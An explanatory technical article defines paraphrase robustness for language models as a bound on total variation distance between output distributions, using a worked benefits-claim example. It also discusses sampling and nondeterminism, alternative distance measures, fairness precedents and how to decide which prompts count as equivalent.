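# Paraphrase robustness as a design requirement for AI systems, measured by total variation distance

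## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust to paraphrase?

An AI system is robust to paraphrase if rewording a request, without changing what it asks, leaves the probabilities of the system's possible outputs nearly unchanged. The property matters chiefly for large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and reply in text to whatever someone writes to them. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, note that humans generally cope well with differences of phrasing, while LLMs can be surprisingly sensitive to them. ("Paraphrase robustness" also names the survival of text watermarks and AI-text detectors when someone rewords the text, which is a different property.)

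### From a prompt to an output distribution

The text that goes into a language model is called the prompt. It contains what the user types and often a developer's instructions, which the user never sees. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

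Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. A low temperature gives the most likely tokens nearly all the probability, while a high one gives unlikely tokens more. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the token probabilities along it. The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for all possible replies, given a fixed prompt and fixed settings. A user sees a single draw from it. In many applications, only part of the reply matters. For example, an assistant that handles benefit claims may write three paragraphs, while the surrounding software records only whether it approved the claim, denied it or referred it to a caseworker. The probability of "approve" is the sum of the probabilities of all replies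 that end in approval. Doing the same for the other two outcomes reduces the output distribution to three numbers.

The settings that a tester can fix have changed. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that these models reject the temperature parameter. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists temperature and two related sampling controls as no longer supported in Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always writes out reasoning before it answers, and an "effort" setting controls how much. Effort defaults to medium, whereas the previous Opus model defaulted to high. A tester who switches between the two without setting effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level.

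### Paraphrases and near misses

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two stretches of language, from a phrase up to a whole document, that mean the same thing even if their vocabulary and grammar differ. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" qualify, although they share no words. For prompts it helps to be a little stricter: a paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep what is asked, and every fact and constraint given, unchanged. Take these two messages to the benefits assistant:

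- "I earn £900 a month before tax and have two children. Can I get help with my rent?"
- "Can I get help with my rent? I have two children, and my pay before tax is £900 a month."

Now suppose the second message had ended "and I take home £900 a month". It would read as naturally and look as close to the original, but it would describe a different income, since take-home pay is what remains after tax. An assistant would be wrong to treat it the same as the original.

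The number of words that change is therefore a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Wahle points out that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning. Whether two sentences are equivalent can also depend on the setting. Wahle observes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close to equivalent in ordinary talk. A program that calculates drug doses for animals would need the breed, though, and people can reasonably disagree about which differences matter in a given setting.

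### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) puts a number on the difference between two output distributions. If P and Q are the distributions and y runs over the possible outputs,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\,|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

The result lies between 0, when the distributions are identical, and 1, when they have no output in common. Suppose the benefits assistant responds to two wordings of one claim with these probabilities:

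| Decision | First wording | Second wording | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Deny | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Refer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 0.30, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.15. We halve the sum because it counts the probability that moves from "approve" to "deny" twice, once under each answer. If 1,000 applicants with identical circumstances all switched from the first wording to the second, the assistant would approve about 150 fewer of them and deny about 150 more.

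*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also defines TV, equivalently, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, where an event is any set of outputs. In the example, the event "deny" has a difference of 0.15 (0.35 against 0.20), and no other event has a larger one. TV therefore also limits how much anyone can gain by choosing the wording.

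Total variation distance (TV) depends on what counts as an output, so a TV figure is hard to interpret without a stated list of outputs. If an auditor of the benefits assistant records only whether a caseworker sees the claim, the probability is 0.10 under both wordings and the distance is zero. If the auditor compares the decision letters word for word, the distance may be close to 1 even when the decisions agree, because the two prompts may lead to differently phrased letters. Merging outputs into broader categories can lower TV but never raise it.

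Price and colleagues developed their methods to compare two servers running nominally the same model, but total variation (TV) distance can also directly compare one server's outputs on two prompts. Their reasons for preferring it to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence still apply. TV stays between 0 and 1, but Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one distribution rules out something the other can produce, which happens easily when software cuts off the least likely tokens.

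### The requirement

Write P(· | x) for the output distribution that a system gives to prompt x. The system has paraphrase robustness at level ε if

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid x),\,P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all equivalent prompts } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The two wordings in the table are compatible with the requirement at ε = 0.2 and violate it at ε = 0.1. Setting ε to zero would require identical behaviour, which *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes as the ideal for "a perfect world model". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires exact equality, but only of the estimated confidence in a given answer. Real systems will fall short of identical behaviour, so a positive ε limits how much their behaviour may differ between paraphrases.

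The words "for all" make this a condition on the worst-case distance, the largest TV within a set of equivalent prompts. Suppose a claim has 100 wordings, of which 99 produce the same distribution and one produces a distribution at distance 0.4 from it. The average distance over all pairs is only 0.008, but the system still fails at ε = 0.1, because a user who happens to write the hundredth wording gets a different service. Testing a finite list of prompts can catch a violation but cannot by itself show that none exists.

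Whether a system passes depends on its settings. Lowering the temperature, for example, can reduce the TV distance between two wordings or increase it. Suppose the assistant's decision is a single token and the probabilities in the table hold at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the assistant would approve under both wordings, and the distance would fall from 0.15 to 0. But suppose a borderline claim has a 0.51 probability of approval under one wording and 0.49 under the other, with denial as the only alternative. At temperature 1 the distance is only 0.02. At temperature 0 it is 1, because the assistant always approves the claim under the first wording and always denies it under the second.

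### Accuracy is a separate matter

The requirement limits how much a system's treatment of a case can vary with the wording, but it doesn't require that treatment to be correct. An assistant that denied every claim would satisfy it at ε = 0 and be wrong about every eligible applicant. General definitions of robustness tend to blur this distinction. Kumar and Mishra describe output that remains "stable or correct" under disturbance, and they count sensitivity to prompt variations as one of seven dimensions of robustness, alongside others such as resistance to deliberate attacks.

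Measurements also show that a model can be more robust to paraphrase on a task where it is less accurate. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs classify texts under 30 rewordings of the task description. They averaged the predicted class probabilities over the rewordings and defined "sensitivity" as the entropy of that average, a measure of how spread out it is, scaled so that 0 means every rewording gave the same class. Sensitivity can be computed without knowing the correct answers. With the simplest prompts, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.127 on a set of questions to classify by type and 0.043 on a set drawn from the Web of Science database. Its F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, was 0.848 on the first set and 0.627 on the second.

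A system can likewise be equally accurate under two wordings and still be unstable. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 claims right under each wording. The 20 errors may fall on the same claims both times or on entirely different ones. If they fall on entirely different claims, 40 applicants would get the correct result under one wording and the wrong result under the other.

Errica and colleagues also use the TV formula, but their "consistency" score applies it to two different texts from the same category, after averaging over rewordings, so it doesn't measure the distance between paraphrases. Their sensitivity score, a scaled entropy, reflects the ordinary randomness of sampling as well as the effect of wording. If the benefits assistant gave 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on every possible wording, the TV would be zero, but the scaled entropy would be 0.73. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this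 problem by setting the temperature to zero.

### Rerun variation

An AI system can give different outputs to the same prompt, so a test of paraphrase robustness has to separate this rerun variation from the effect of wording. In the benefits example, two runs of the first wording produce different decisions 46% of the time from sampling alone, and one run of each wording produces different decisions 53.5% of the time. A tester who looked only at the flip rate, the share of cases in which the recorded answer changes with the paraphrase, would report instability in more than half of cases, although most of it would have occurred without rewording. The same caution applies to "output consistency", which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines as the share of samples with identical predictions across prompt templates.

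Even at temperature 0, a served model can give different replies to the same prompt. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs side by side, describes that setting as deterministic, which is true of the rule for picking tokens but not of served models' outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

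This happens because computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. Price and colleagues found related noise in the token probabilities of five Qwen models. Two of the three methods they tried for one step of the computation gave repeatable probabilities when a query ran alone but noisy ones when it shared a batch. The third was noisy even when the query ran alone.

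A fair test therefore reruns the unchanged prompt as a baseline. *Compared to What?*, a 2026 paper on how to choose such baselines, suggests that a real effect of changing a prompt should probably exceed the variation from repeated sampling; *Compared to What?* also treats paraphrase itself as a kind of placebo when the change under study is something else. Several experiments have made the comparison, none of them in TV:

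- Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, counted distinct replies at temperature 0. For gpt-4o-mini they made up 24% of runs with the prompt unchanged and 57% with small rewordings. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters the shares were 9% and 27%. Any altered word makes a reply distinct, so these figures include harmless differences. At temperature 0.7 nearly every reply was distinct with or without rewording, and the measure could no longer tell the two apart.
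- *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels texts. Two reruns at temperature 0 matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.95 and 0.91, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. After an equivalent rewrite of the judge's instructions it fell to 0.68.
- In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered 30 open-ended queries and paraphrases of them. The average similarity between replies was 0.821 within one prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases.

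The last result suggests that rewording has little effect on the general content of models' open-ended writing. The TV could still be large, because two sets of replies can be very similar without having a single reply in common. The judge outputs a label that somebody will act on, and the effect of wording on that label was much larger than the variation between reruns.

### How researchers came to test with reworded inputs

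Research on small input changes dates back to at least 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible alterations could make neural networks misclassify images. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues and Bouraoui and colleagues found that the knowledge a language model appears to contain depends on the prompt's exact wording. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a dataset that provides several paraphrased templates for each fact. That same year, Zhao and colleagues showed that reordering the examples in a prompt could reduce accuracy on a sentiment task almost to chance.

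A larger test followed in 2024, when *State of What Art?* assembled some 5,000 paraphrased instructions, with manual checks, and ran 20 LLMs on 39 tasks, for more than 6.5 million evaluated instances. Models' performance varied widely with the paraphrase, which made single-prompt comparisons between models hard to trust. Researchers then turned from benchmark averages to individual requests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues looked for the worst prompt among equivalent variants. They found that even strong models did substantially worse on it, and that it was often hard to predict which prompt would be worst.

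*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) calls the mechanism behind prompt sensitivity "poorly understood" and tries to bound how much an output's log-probability can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. Most earlier studies recorded changes in accuracy or in the final answer, which are easier to observe than a whole distribution.

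## What does a given total variation distance guarantee?

If the total variation distance (TV) between two prompts' output distributions is at most ε, swapping one prompt for the other cannot raise the probability of any outcome by more than ε. The same number limits how much anyone can gain on average from the swap. Both facts follow from the definition of TV.

### The largest difference for any set of outputs

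Let P and Q be the two output distributions, and let A be the set of outputs that are more likely under P than under Q. Both distributions add up to 1, so P's excess over Q inside A equals Q's excess over P outside it. The sum of absolute differences counts this amount twice, and half the sum is therefore P(A) − Q(A). No other set shows a larger difference, because removing an output from A gives up a positive difference and adding one from outside brings in a difference of zero or less. So

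$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=P(A)-Q(A)=\max_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

In the benefits example, the probabilities of approval, denial and referral were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 under the first wording and 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 under the second, so A contains only "approve". A tester could check every set of three decisions by hand, but 50 possible outputs form about a quadrillion sets. The total variation distance is the most that the probability of any of these sets can differ between the two wordings.

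Price and colleagues describe the same guarantee as a limit on detection. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the two wordings, submits the claim and shows an observer only the decision. With the best strategy, the observer can identify the wording with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 57.5% here, compared with 50% for guessing.

TV is also the smallest possible rate at which individual decisions under the two wordings disagree. The two distributions share a probability of 0.55 for approval, 0.20 for denial and 0.10 for referral, or 0.85 in all, so the decisions can agree in at most 85% of cases, however the random draws are coordinated. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) notes that there is always a way of coordinating the draws, called an optimal coupling, that reaches this limit. Separate runs of a real system draw independently,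 so in this example they disagree 53.5% of the time.

### What a change of wording can be worth

Suppose each output y is worth u(y) to somebody, with a lowest value a and a highest value b. The differences P(y) − Q(y) add up to zero, so subtracting a from every payoff does not affect the difference in expected payoff:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u]-\mathbb{E}_Q[u]=\sum_y (P(y)-Q(y))\,(u(y)-a)\;\le\;(b-a)\sum_{y\in A}(P(y)-Q(y))=(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

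The inequality holds because outputs outside A add nothing positive to the sum, and inside A, u(y) − a is at most b − a. The two sides are equal for a payoff that is b on A and a everywhere else, so a tighter bound would require knowing more about the payoff. Gibbs and Su (2002) state the same result for payoffs between −1 and 1 in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten ways to compare distributions.

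If an approval is worth £10,000 to the applicant and the other decisions are worth nothing, the expected payoff is £7,000 under the first wording and £5,500 under the second. The difference of £1,500 equals the bound, 0.15 × £10,000. If a denial instead entitles the applicant to a £2,000 hardship payment and a referral is still worth nothing, payoffs still range from £0 to £10,000, so the bound is still £1,500. But the difference falls to £1,200, because the applicant loses less when a denial replaces an approval.

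The bound applies only when the payoff has a finite range, and if that range is wide, even a small TV can allow a large gain. At a TV of 0.001, rewording a request about a £10 million contract could be worth £10,000. The list of outputs must also include everything the payoff depends on. For example, a TV computed over the three decisions doesn't limit what an applicant could gain from a letter that gives better grounds for appeal. The bound also covers only a single submission, so it doesn't apply to someone who can submit many times and keep the best result.

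Accuracy is a payoff too, worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's expected accuracy on a set of questions is 10 percentage points higher with one template than with another, the average TV between its answer distributions must be at least 0.10. A large TV doesn't imply a difference in accuracy, since equal accuracy is compatible with any TV from 0 to 1.

### Several rewordings, several decisions

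At each output, the gap between P and a third distribution R is at most the gap between P and Q plus the gap between Q and R. Adding up over all outputs gives the triangle inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,R)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\mathrm{TV}(Q,R).$$

The triangle inequality reduces the number of comparisons a tester needs. If 20 rewordings each lie within 0.05 of the original prompt, then any two of them lie within 0.10 of each other, so 20 comparisons bound the distances between all 190 pairs. Small steps can also add up. Ten successive rewordings, each at distance 0.02 from the one before, can end up 0.20 from the original prompt, and a requirement that limited only single edits would allow this.

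Distances also accumulate when a system makes several decisions. Suppose it makes k independent decisions and a change of wording shifts each by a TV of at most ε. With coordinated draws, each decision agrees across the two wordings with probability at least 1 − ε, so all k agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The TV between the two complete records is therefore at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

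At ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.10 for ten decisions and 0.63 for a hundred. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) uses a similar argument to prove a simpler limit, kε.

The true distance can be far below these limits. Suppose two systems each have a TV of 0.02 per decision. The first approves with probability 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under the other. The second always approves under one wording and approves with probability 0.98 under the other. After 100 independent decisions, the TV between the records is about 0.16 for the first system and 0.87 for the second. As *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) points out, the per-decision distances do not determine the combined distance, even approximately. The best general range, given by Kontorovich (2024) in *On the tensorization of the variational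 distance*, runs from the square root of the sum of the squared distances to their plain sum, up to constant factors. A tester who needs a tighter figure has to use the probabilities under each wording.

### Grouping outputs, and why raw text is a poor unit

Merging outputs into groups cannot raise TV. For any group G,

$$|P(G)-Q(G)|\le\sum_{y\in G}|P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

because positive and negative differences inside the group can cancel on the left but not on the right. This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, which covers any rule, even a random one, that turns an output into something else. If a program reads the assistant's reply and schedules a payment, the payment schedules cannot differ more between wordings than the replies did. The rule has to be the same for both prompts, however. An LLM judge that sees the user's message as well as the reply could treat identical replies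 differently, and then the inequality no longer applies.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example. A model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a rewording with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases call for the same action, and their combined probability stays at 0.60. If all other replies keep their probabilities, the total variation distance is 0.25 over phrases and 0 over actions.

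Discarding outputs, unlike merging them, can raise TV. Suppose the program cannot read 80% of the replies under either wording. Approvals and denials each make up 10% of all replies under one wording, compared with 15% approvals and 5% denials under the other. The TV is 0.05. A tester who drops the unreadable replies and rescales the rest will get approval rates of 50% and 75% and report a TV of 0.25. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to produce outcomes with stated probabilities, avoids this error by treating "invalid" as an outcome.

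Grouping matters most for long replies. Suppose the assistant reaches the same decision under both wordings, but its letter has 20 places where it can use either of two interchangeable phrases. At each place, it independently picks the more formal phrase with probability 0.7 under one wording and 0.3 under the other. The TV is 0.4 at a single place and about 0.93 over the whole letter, although the TV between the decisions is 0.

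Much smaller differences per token can have this effect. The limit 1 − (1 − ε)^k also holds for steps that depend on one another, such as the tokens of a reply, provided the TV at each step is at most ε whenever the earlier steps are identical. A difference of 0.002 per token allows a TV of up to 0.63 over 500 tokens. Price and colleagues measured 0.586 over 500 tokens when two serving programs ran the same small Qwen model on the same prompt, and the distance grew with length. Because TV can be this high without any rewording, a high TV over raw text is weak evidence that a paraphrase has changed what the user learns or receives.

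### Other ways to compare distributions

Three other measures often appear in place of TV. The last column of the table shows each one applied to the two wordings in the benefits example.

| Measure | How it compares P with Q | Possible values | Benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences | 0 to 1 | 0.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Average, over outputs drawn from P, of log(P/Q) | 0 to infinity | 0.082 bits; 0.091 with P and Q exchanged |
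| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Mean of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint | 0 to 1 bit | 0.021 bits |
| Wasserstein distance | Least average distance that probability must travel to turn P into Q | 0 to the largest distance between outcomes | 0.30, if referral lies midway between denial and approval, one unit from each |

KL divergence is better than TV for tracking progress on long texts. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the average KL divergences at each token, whereas TV has no such rule. TV also can't exceed 1, which makes improvements hard to see when it starts near that limit. If a developer makes a model's essays less sensitive to wording, TV over full texts might fall only from 0.999 to 0.99 while KL divergence falls by a large amount. A bound on KL divergence also guarantees a bound on TV. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of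 half the KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms, so a KL divergence of 0.02 ensures a TV of at most 0.10. But KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which makes it awkward for a requirement on all pairs of prompts.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite. It equals the information, in bits, that one output gives about which of two equally likely prompts produced it. It is more informative than TV for an auditor who will see many decisions and wants to know how quickly a difference will show up. Of the two systems with a TV of 0.02 per decision, the one with approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.0003 bits. The one with probabilities of 1 and 0.98 has a higher divergence, 0.010 bits, because a single denial reveals which wording was used.

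Wasserstein distance is the natural choice when some outcomes are closer together than others. Suppose a model rates a product from one to five stars. If it always gives 3 stars under one wording and 4 under another, the TV is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 1 star. If it always gives 1 star under one wording and 5 under the other, the TV is still 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 4 stars. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) explains that TV is the Wasserstein distance when every pair of different outcomes counts as one unit apart. On the five-star scale, a result of Gibbs and Su implies that the Wasserstein distance, measured in stars, is between one and four times the TV.

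Wasserstein distance is the better measure for a shop that publishes average ratings, because it limits how far the average can move. But if the shop removes every product rated below 4 stars, the step from 3 to 4 matters more to a seller than the step from 1 to 3. Wasserstein distance requires someone to fix the distances between outcomes in advance, and its guarantee covers only payoffs that differ between outcomes by no more than those distances. TV needs no such choice and covers every use of the rating, but it counts harmless one-star changes in full.

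### Worst case and average

Suppose a tester compares 20 paraphrases with an original prompt and finds a distance of 0.01 for 19 of them and 0.80 for the other. The average distance is 0.0495. If an approval is worth £10,000 and nothing else has value, someone who picks a paraphrase at random instead of using the original prompt will gain or lose at most £495 on average. Someone who knows about the outlier can expect to gain up to £8,000 by using or avoiding it.

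The average is the right figure for someone whose wording is a random draw from the tester's source, but many people's wording is not. If the twentieth paraphrase is how people tend to write in a second language, those applicants face the distance of 0.80 every time, and the nineteen harmless paraphrases don't help them. A low average limits how common such wordings can be among the paraphrases, but it doesn't show who will use them. With an average of 0.0495, at most about 6% of the paraphrases can lie at a distance of 0.80 or more.

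### Deterministic output

A system that always gives the same output to the same prompt puts all the probability on that output, so every distance is 0 or 1, as with the borderline claim at temperature 0.

For a deterministic system, the average TV distance from the original prompt equals the flip rate, so studies that report flip rates have measured average TV directly, as long as the output really was deterministic. The worst-case distance is much less informative. It is 1 if any paraphrase in the set changes the answer, whether the set contains ten paraphrases or a million, so every ε below 1 sets the same requirement as ε = 0.

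A system with random output can lower the probability of approval in small steps as the description of a claim shifts from clearly eligible to clearly ineligible, while a deterministic system has to switch from approval to denial somewhere. Randomizing gives similar claims similar chances of approval, but it decides borderline claims by chance, so two people with the same claim may get different decisions.

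### A precedent in the study of fairness

The idea of limiting differences between output distributions has a well-known precedent in research on discrimination. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, considered systems that sort people, such as university admissions or the choice of which credit card to advertise. They proposed that similar people should receive similar distributions over outcomes. A function d(x, y) states how different two people are for the task at hand, M(x) is the distribution over outcomes for person x, and the system must satisfy

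$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

where D is a distance between distributions. TV is one of the two distances they use.

Paraphrase robustness has the same form, with prompts in place of people. If d is ε for two different prompts that are equivalent and 1 for two that are not, the condition restricts only equivalent prompts, since TV never exceeds 1, and it becomes the requirement at level ε. Dwork and colleagues also proved that the average treatment of two groups can differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance between the groups, measured with d, and this result carries over to prompts. So if two groups of applicants have the same claims and differ only in how they write, the assistant's approval rates for them can differ by at most ε.

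Their other distance is the largest absolute log ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for any one outcome. It is useful because TV limits differences in probability, not ratios. At a TV of 0.01, a harmful output could have a probability of 0.0001 under one wording and 0.0101 under another, about a hundred times as high. A limit of 0.01 on the ratio measure would allow an increase of only about 1%, to 0.000101, and would also keep TV below 0.01. The drawback is that the ratio measure, like KL divergence, can be infinite.

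Dwork and colleagues observe that a system can satisfy their condition by giving everyone the same distribution, even a useless one. They therefore choose the system with the lowest expected loss among all those that satisfy the condition, and they show that a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can find this system efficiently. This method assumes a list of actual individuals, and they note that the set of all possible descriptions of individuals could be vastly larger. A language model receives descriptions, so a developer cannot write down one constraint for every pair of equivalent prompts.

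The most persistent objection concerns d itself. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the availability of such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that what counts as similar in one setting may not in another, and that defining the measure is not simple for policymakers. Paraphrase robustness requires only a decision about whether two prompts are equivalent, not how far apart they are. Mistakes in that decision can still do harm. If the set of equivalent prompts includes both "before tax" and "take home", the requirement forces the assistant to treat different incomes alike. If the set leaves out the way some applicants write, the requirement doesn't protect them.

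## Which prompts count as equivalent, and should their answers always match?

A limit on total variation distance (TV) applies only to prompts that someone has classified as equivalent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore puts the choice of admissible changes before any formal definition of robustness. Researchers use at least four standards of equivalence, and a pair of prompts can easily meet one and fail another.

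### Four standards

Two statements have the same truth conditions if no possible situation would make one true and the other false. This standard rules out changes to the facts in a prompt but not to its instructions, which are neither true nor false. An applicant can replace "Reply in one word" with "Explain your reasoning" without changing the truth of anything in the message.

A paraphrase of a prompt has to ask for the same thing and give the same relevant facts and limits. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) applied this standard to models trained to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. One reworded prompt put the distribution's parameters into a structured data format, another turned the request into a question, and a third began with an unrelated sentence about mild weather. The weather sentence changes the prompt's truth conditions,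 since it could be false, but it is irrelevant to which number to draw.

The payoff standard comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call a description payoff-equivalent to a game if it has the same actions and the same payoffs for every combination of them, apart from renaming. The story around the payoffs can be completely different.

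The fourth standard relies on people's judgement of intent, so two prompts are equivalent if readers who see both agree that the writer wants the same thing. This suits the way people write. Almost any reader would take "I don't have no savings" to mean that the writer has no savings, although by the rules of standard English it means the opposite. But the result depends on who the readers are. A caseworker might treat "my income" and "my pay" as the same, while an accountant would not.

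| Change to the prompt | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply in one word" becomes "Explain your reasoning" | Same truth conditions | Same task and constraints |
| A request for a random number gains a sentence about the weather | Same task and constraints | Same truth conditions |
| "I don't have any savings" becomes "I don't have no savings" | Same intent in people's judgement | Same truth conditions, read literally |
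| A business meeting becomes a talk between friends, with the same points at stake | Same payoffs | Same task and constraints |

Instead of applying these standards directly, software that checks paraphrases automatically often turns each text into a list of numbers and accepts pairs whose lists are close. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.2 for one such distance, and cautions that different models measure closeness differently, especially in specialised fields. "Before tax" and "take home" could well pass such a check even though they mean different things.

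### Wording as evidence

Requiring identical output distributions would be a mistake when the wording carries information that should affect the reply. Suppose an assistant receives two messages, "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day?" and "Max paracetamol dose/24h, healthy adult?" Both ask the same question, but the abbreviations in the second suggest a clinician. Say that clinicians write 10% of the messages in the first style and 80% of those in the second. For a clinician, the best reply is the figure alone; for anyone else, it also includes a warning that many cold remedies contain paracetamol.

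If the assistant assumes the more likely kind of reader for each style, its reply suits 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 85% overall if the two styles are equally common. If it had to treat both styles alike, its best choice would be to include the warning every time, which suits only 55%. Requiring zero distance would therefore reduce the share of readers who get a suitable reply by 30 percentage points. A developer could avoid this loss by requiring robustness only for the dose, which is the same in both replies. The TV is 0 if the recorded output is the dose and 1 if it is whether a warning appears.

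Other cues work similarly. Hurried, unpunctuated writing is some evidence of urgency. "How do I break into a house?" and "How do I get into a house without a key?" may describe the same act, but people who have lost their keys are more likely to write the second. Dialect can be statistical evidence of a person's income or nationality, but most people would want a benefits assistant to disregard it and use the income the applicant has stated.

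Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue more broadly that some sensitivity to prompts is meaningful. They say a prompt affects how a model interprets a task, so researchers should examine the direction in which answers move as well as how much they vary. In one experiment, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, under prompts that emphasized support, contradiction or missing information. This difference in emphasis seems a weak reason to allow different answers, because it may reveal what the user is looking for but doesn't affect whether the two sentences contradict each other.

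### Naming what the decision should ignore

The usual reply to the argument from evidence is to narrow the requirement. Split each prompt into s, everything that the decision may take into account, and w, everything that it should ignore, such as spelling, dialect and the order of sentences. The requirement becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,w),\,P(\cdot\mid s,w')\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } s,\,w \text{ and } w'.$$

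The requirement sets no limit on how much the output may change when s changes. A feature can belong to s for one decision and to w for another. For example, signs of urgency might reasonably affect how soon a caseworker reads a claim, but not whether the applicant qualifies.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) contains a small example. It placed different roles in front of a medical prompt and stated which of them should matter: four medical professions should leave the answers unchanged, and four other roles should not. Smaller models varied much more than larger ones with roles that ought to have made no difference. (The measure was based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the results don't give TV distances.)

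The list of equivalent prompts has to come before the results. Otherwise a developer whose assistant approved fewer claims in one dialect could say afterwards that dialect was relevant evidence, and a critic could call any difference a fault. A list also shows what is lost by ignoring a difference between prompts. An agency may decide to lose some accuracy rather than let dialect count, and somebody has to answer for that choice, as with the similarity measure in Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition.

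### Ambiguous prompts

Rewording an ambiguous prompt can also change which meaning a reader is likely to take from it. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of a paraphrase. It assigns each possible interpretation z of a prompt x a probability p(z | x). The right distribution over answers is the average of the distributions that suit each interpretation, weighted by these probabilities. A change from x to x′ preserves meaning if p(z | x′) is close to p(z | x) in total variation. Because the definition concerns what writers mean, whether a rewording qualifies doesn't depend on the model under test.

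Suppose 40% of applicants who write "I get £900 a month" mean their pay before tax, compared with 70% of those who write "I make £900 a month", and the rest mean take-home pay. The total variation distance between the two distributions of meanings is 0.30, so the sentences don't count as equivalent under the definition, although they look interchangeable. If a claim qualifies only when the figure is before tax, an assistant that chose an interpretation at random with these probabilities would approve 40% of claims under the first wording and 70% under the second, entirely because of the ambiguity.

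More generally, if a system treats each interpretation the same way whatever the wording, its outputs cannot differ by more than the interpretations do, by the data-processing inequality. An output distance of 0.50 in this example therefore could not come from the ambiguity alone. "Approximately equal" also needs a numerical limit. If testers accept rewordings that shift the interpretations by 0.05, a limit of ε = 0.02 on the outputs could fail a system for following those shifts correctly.

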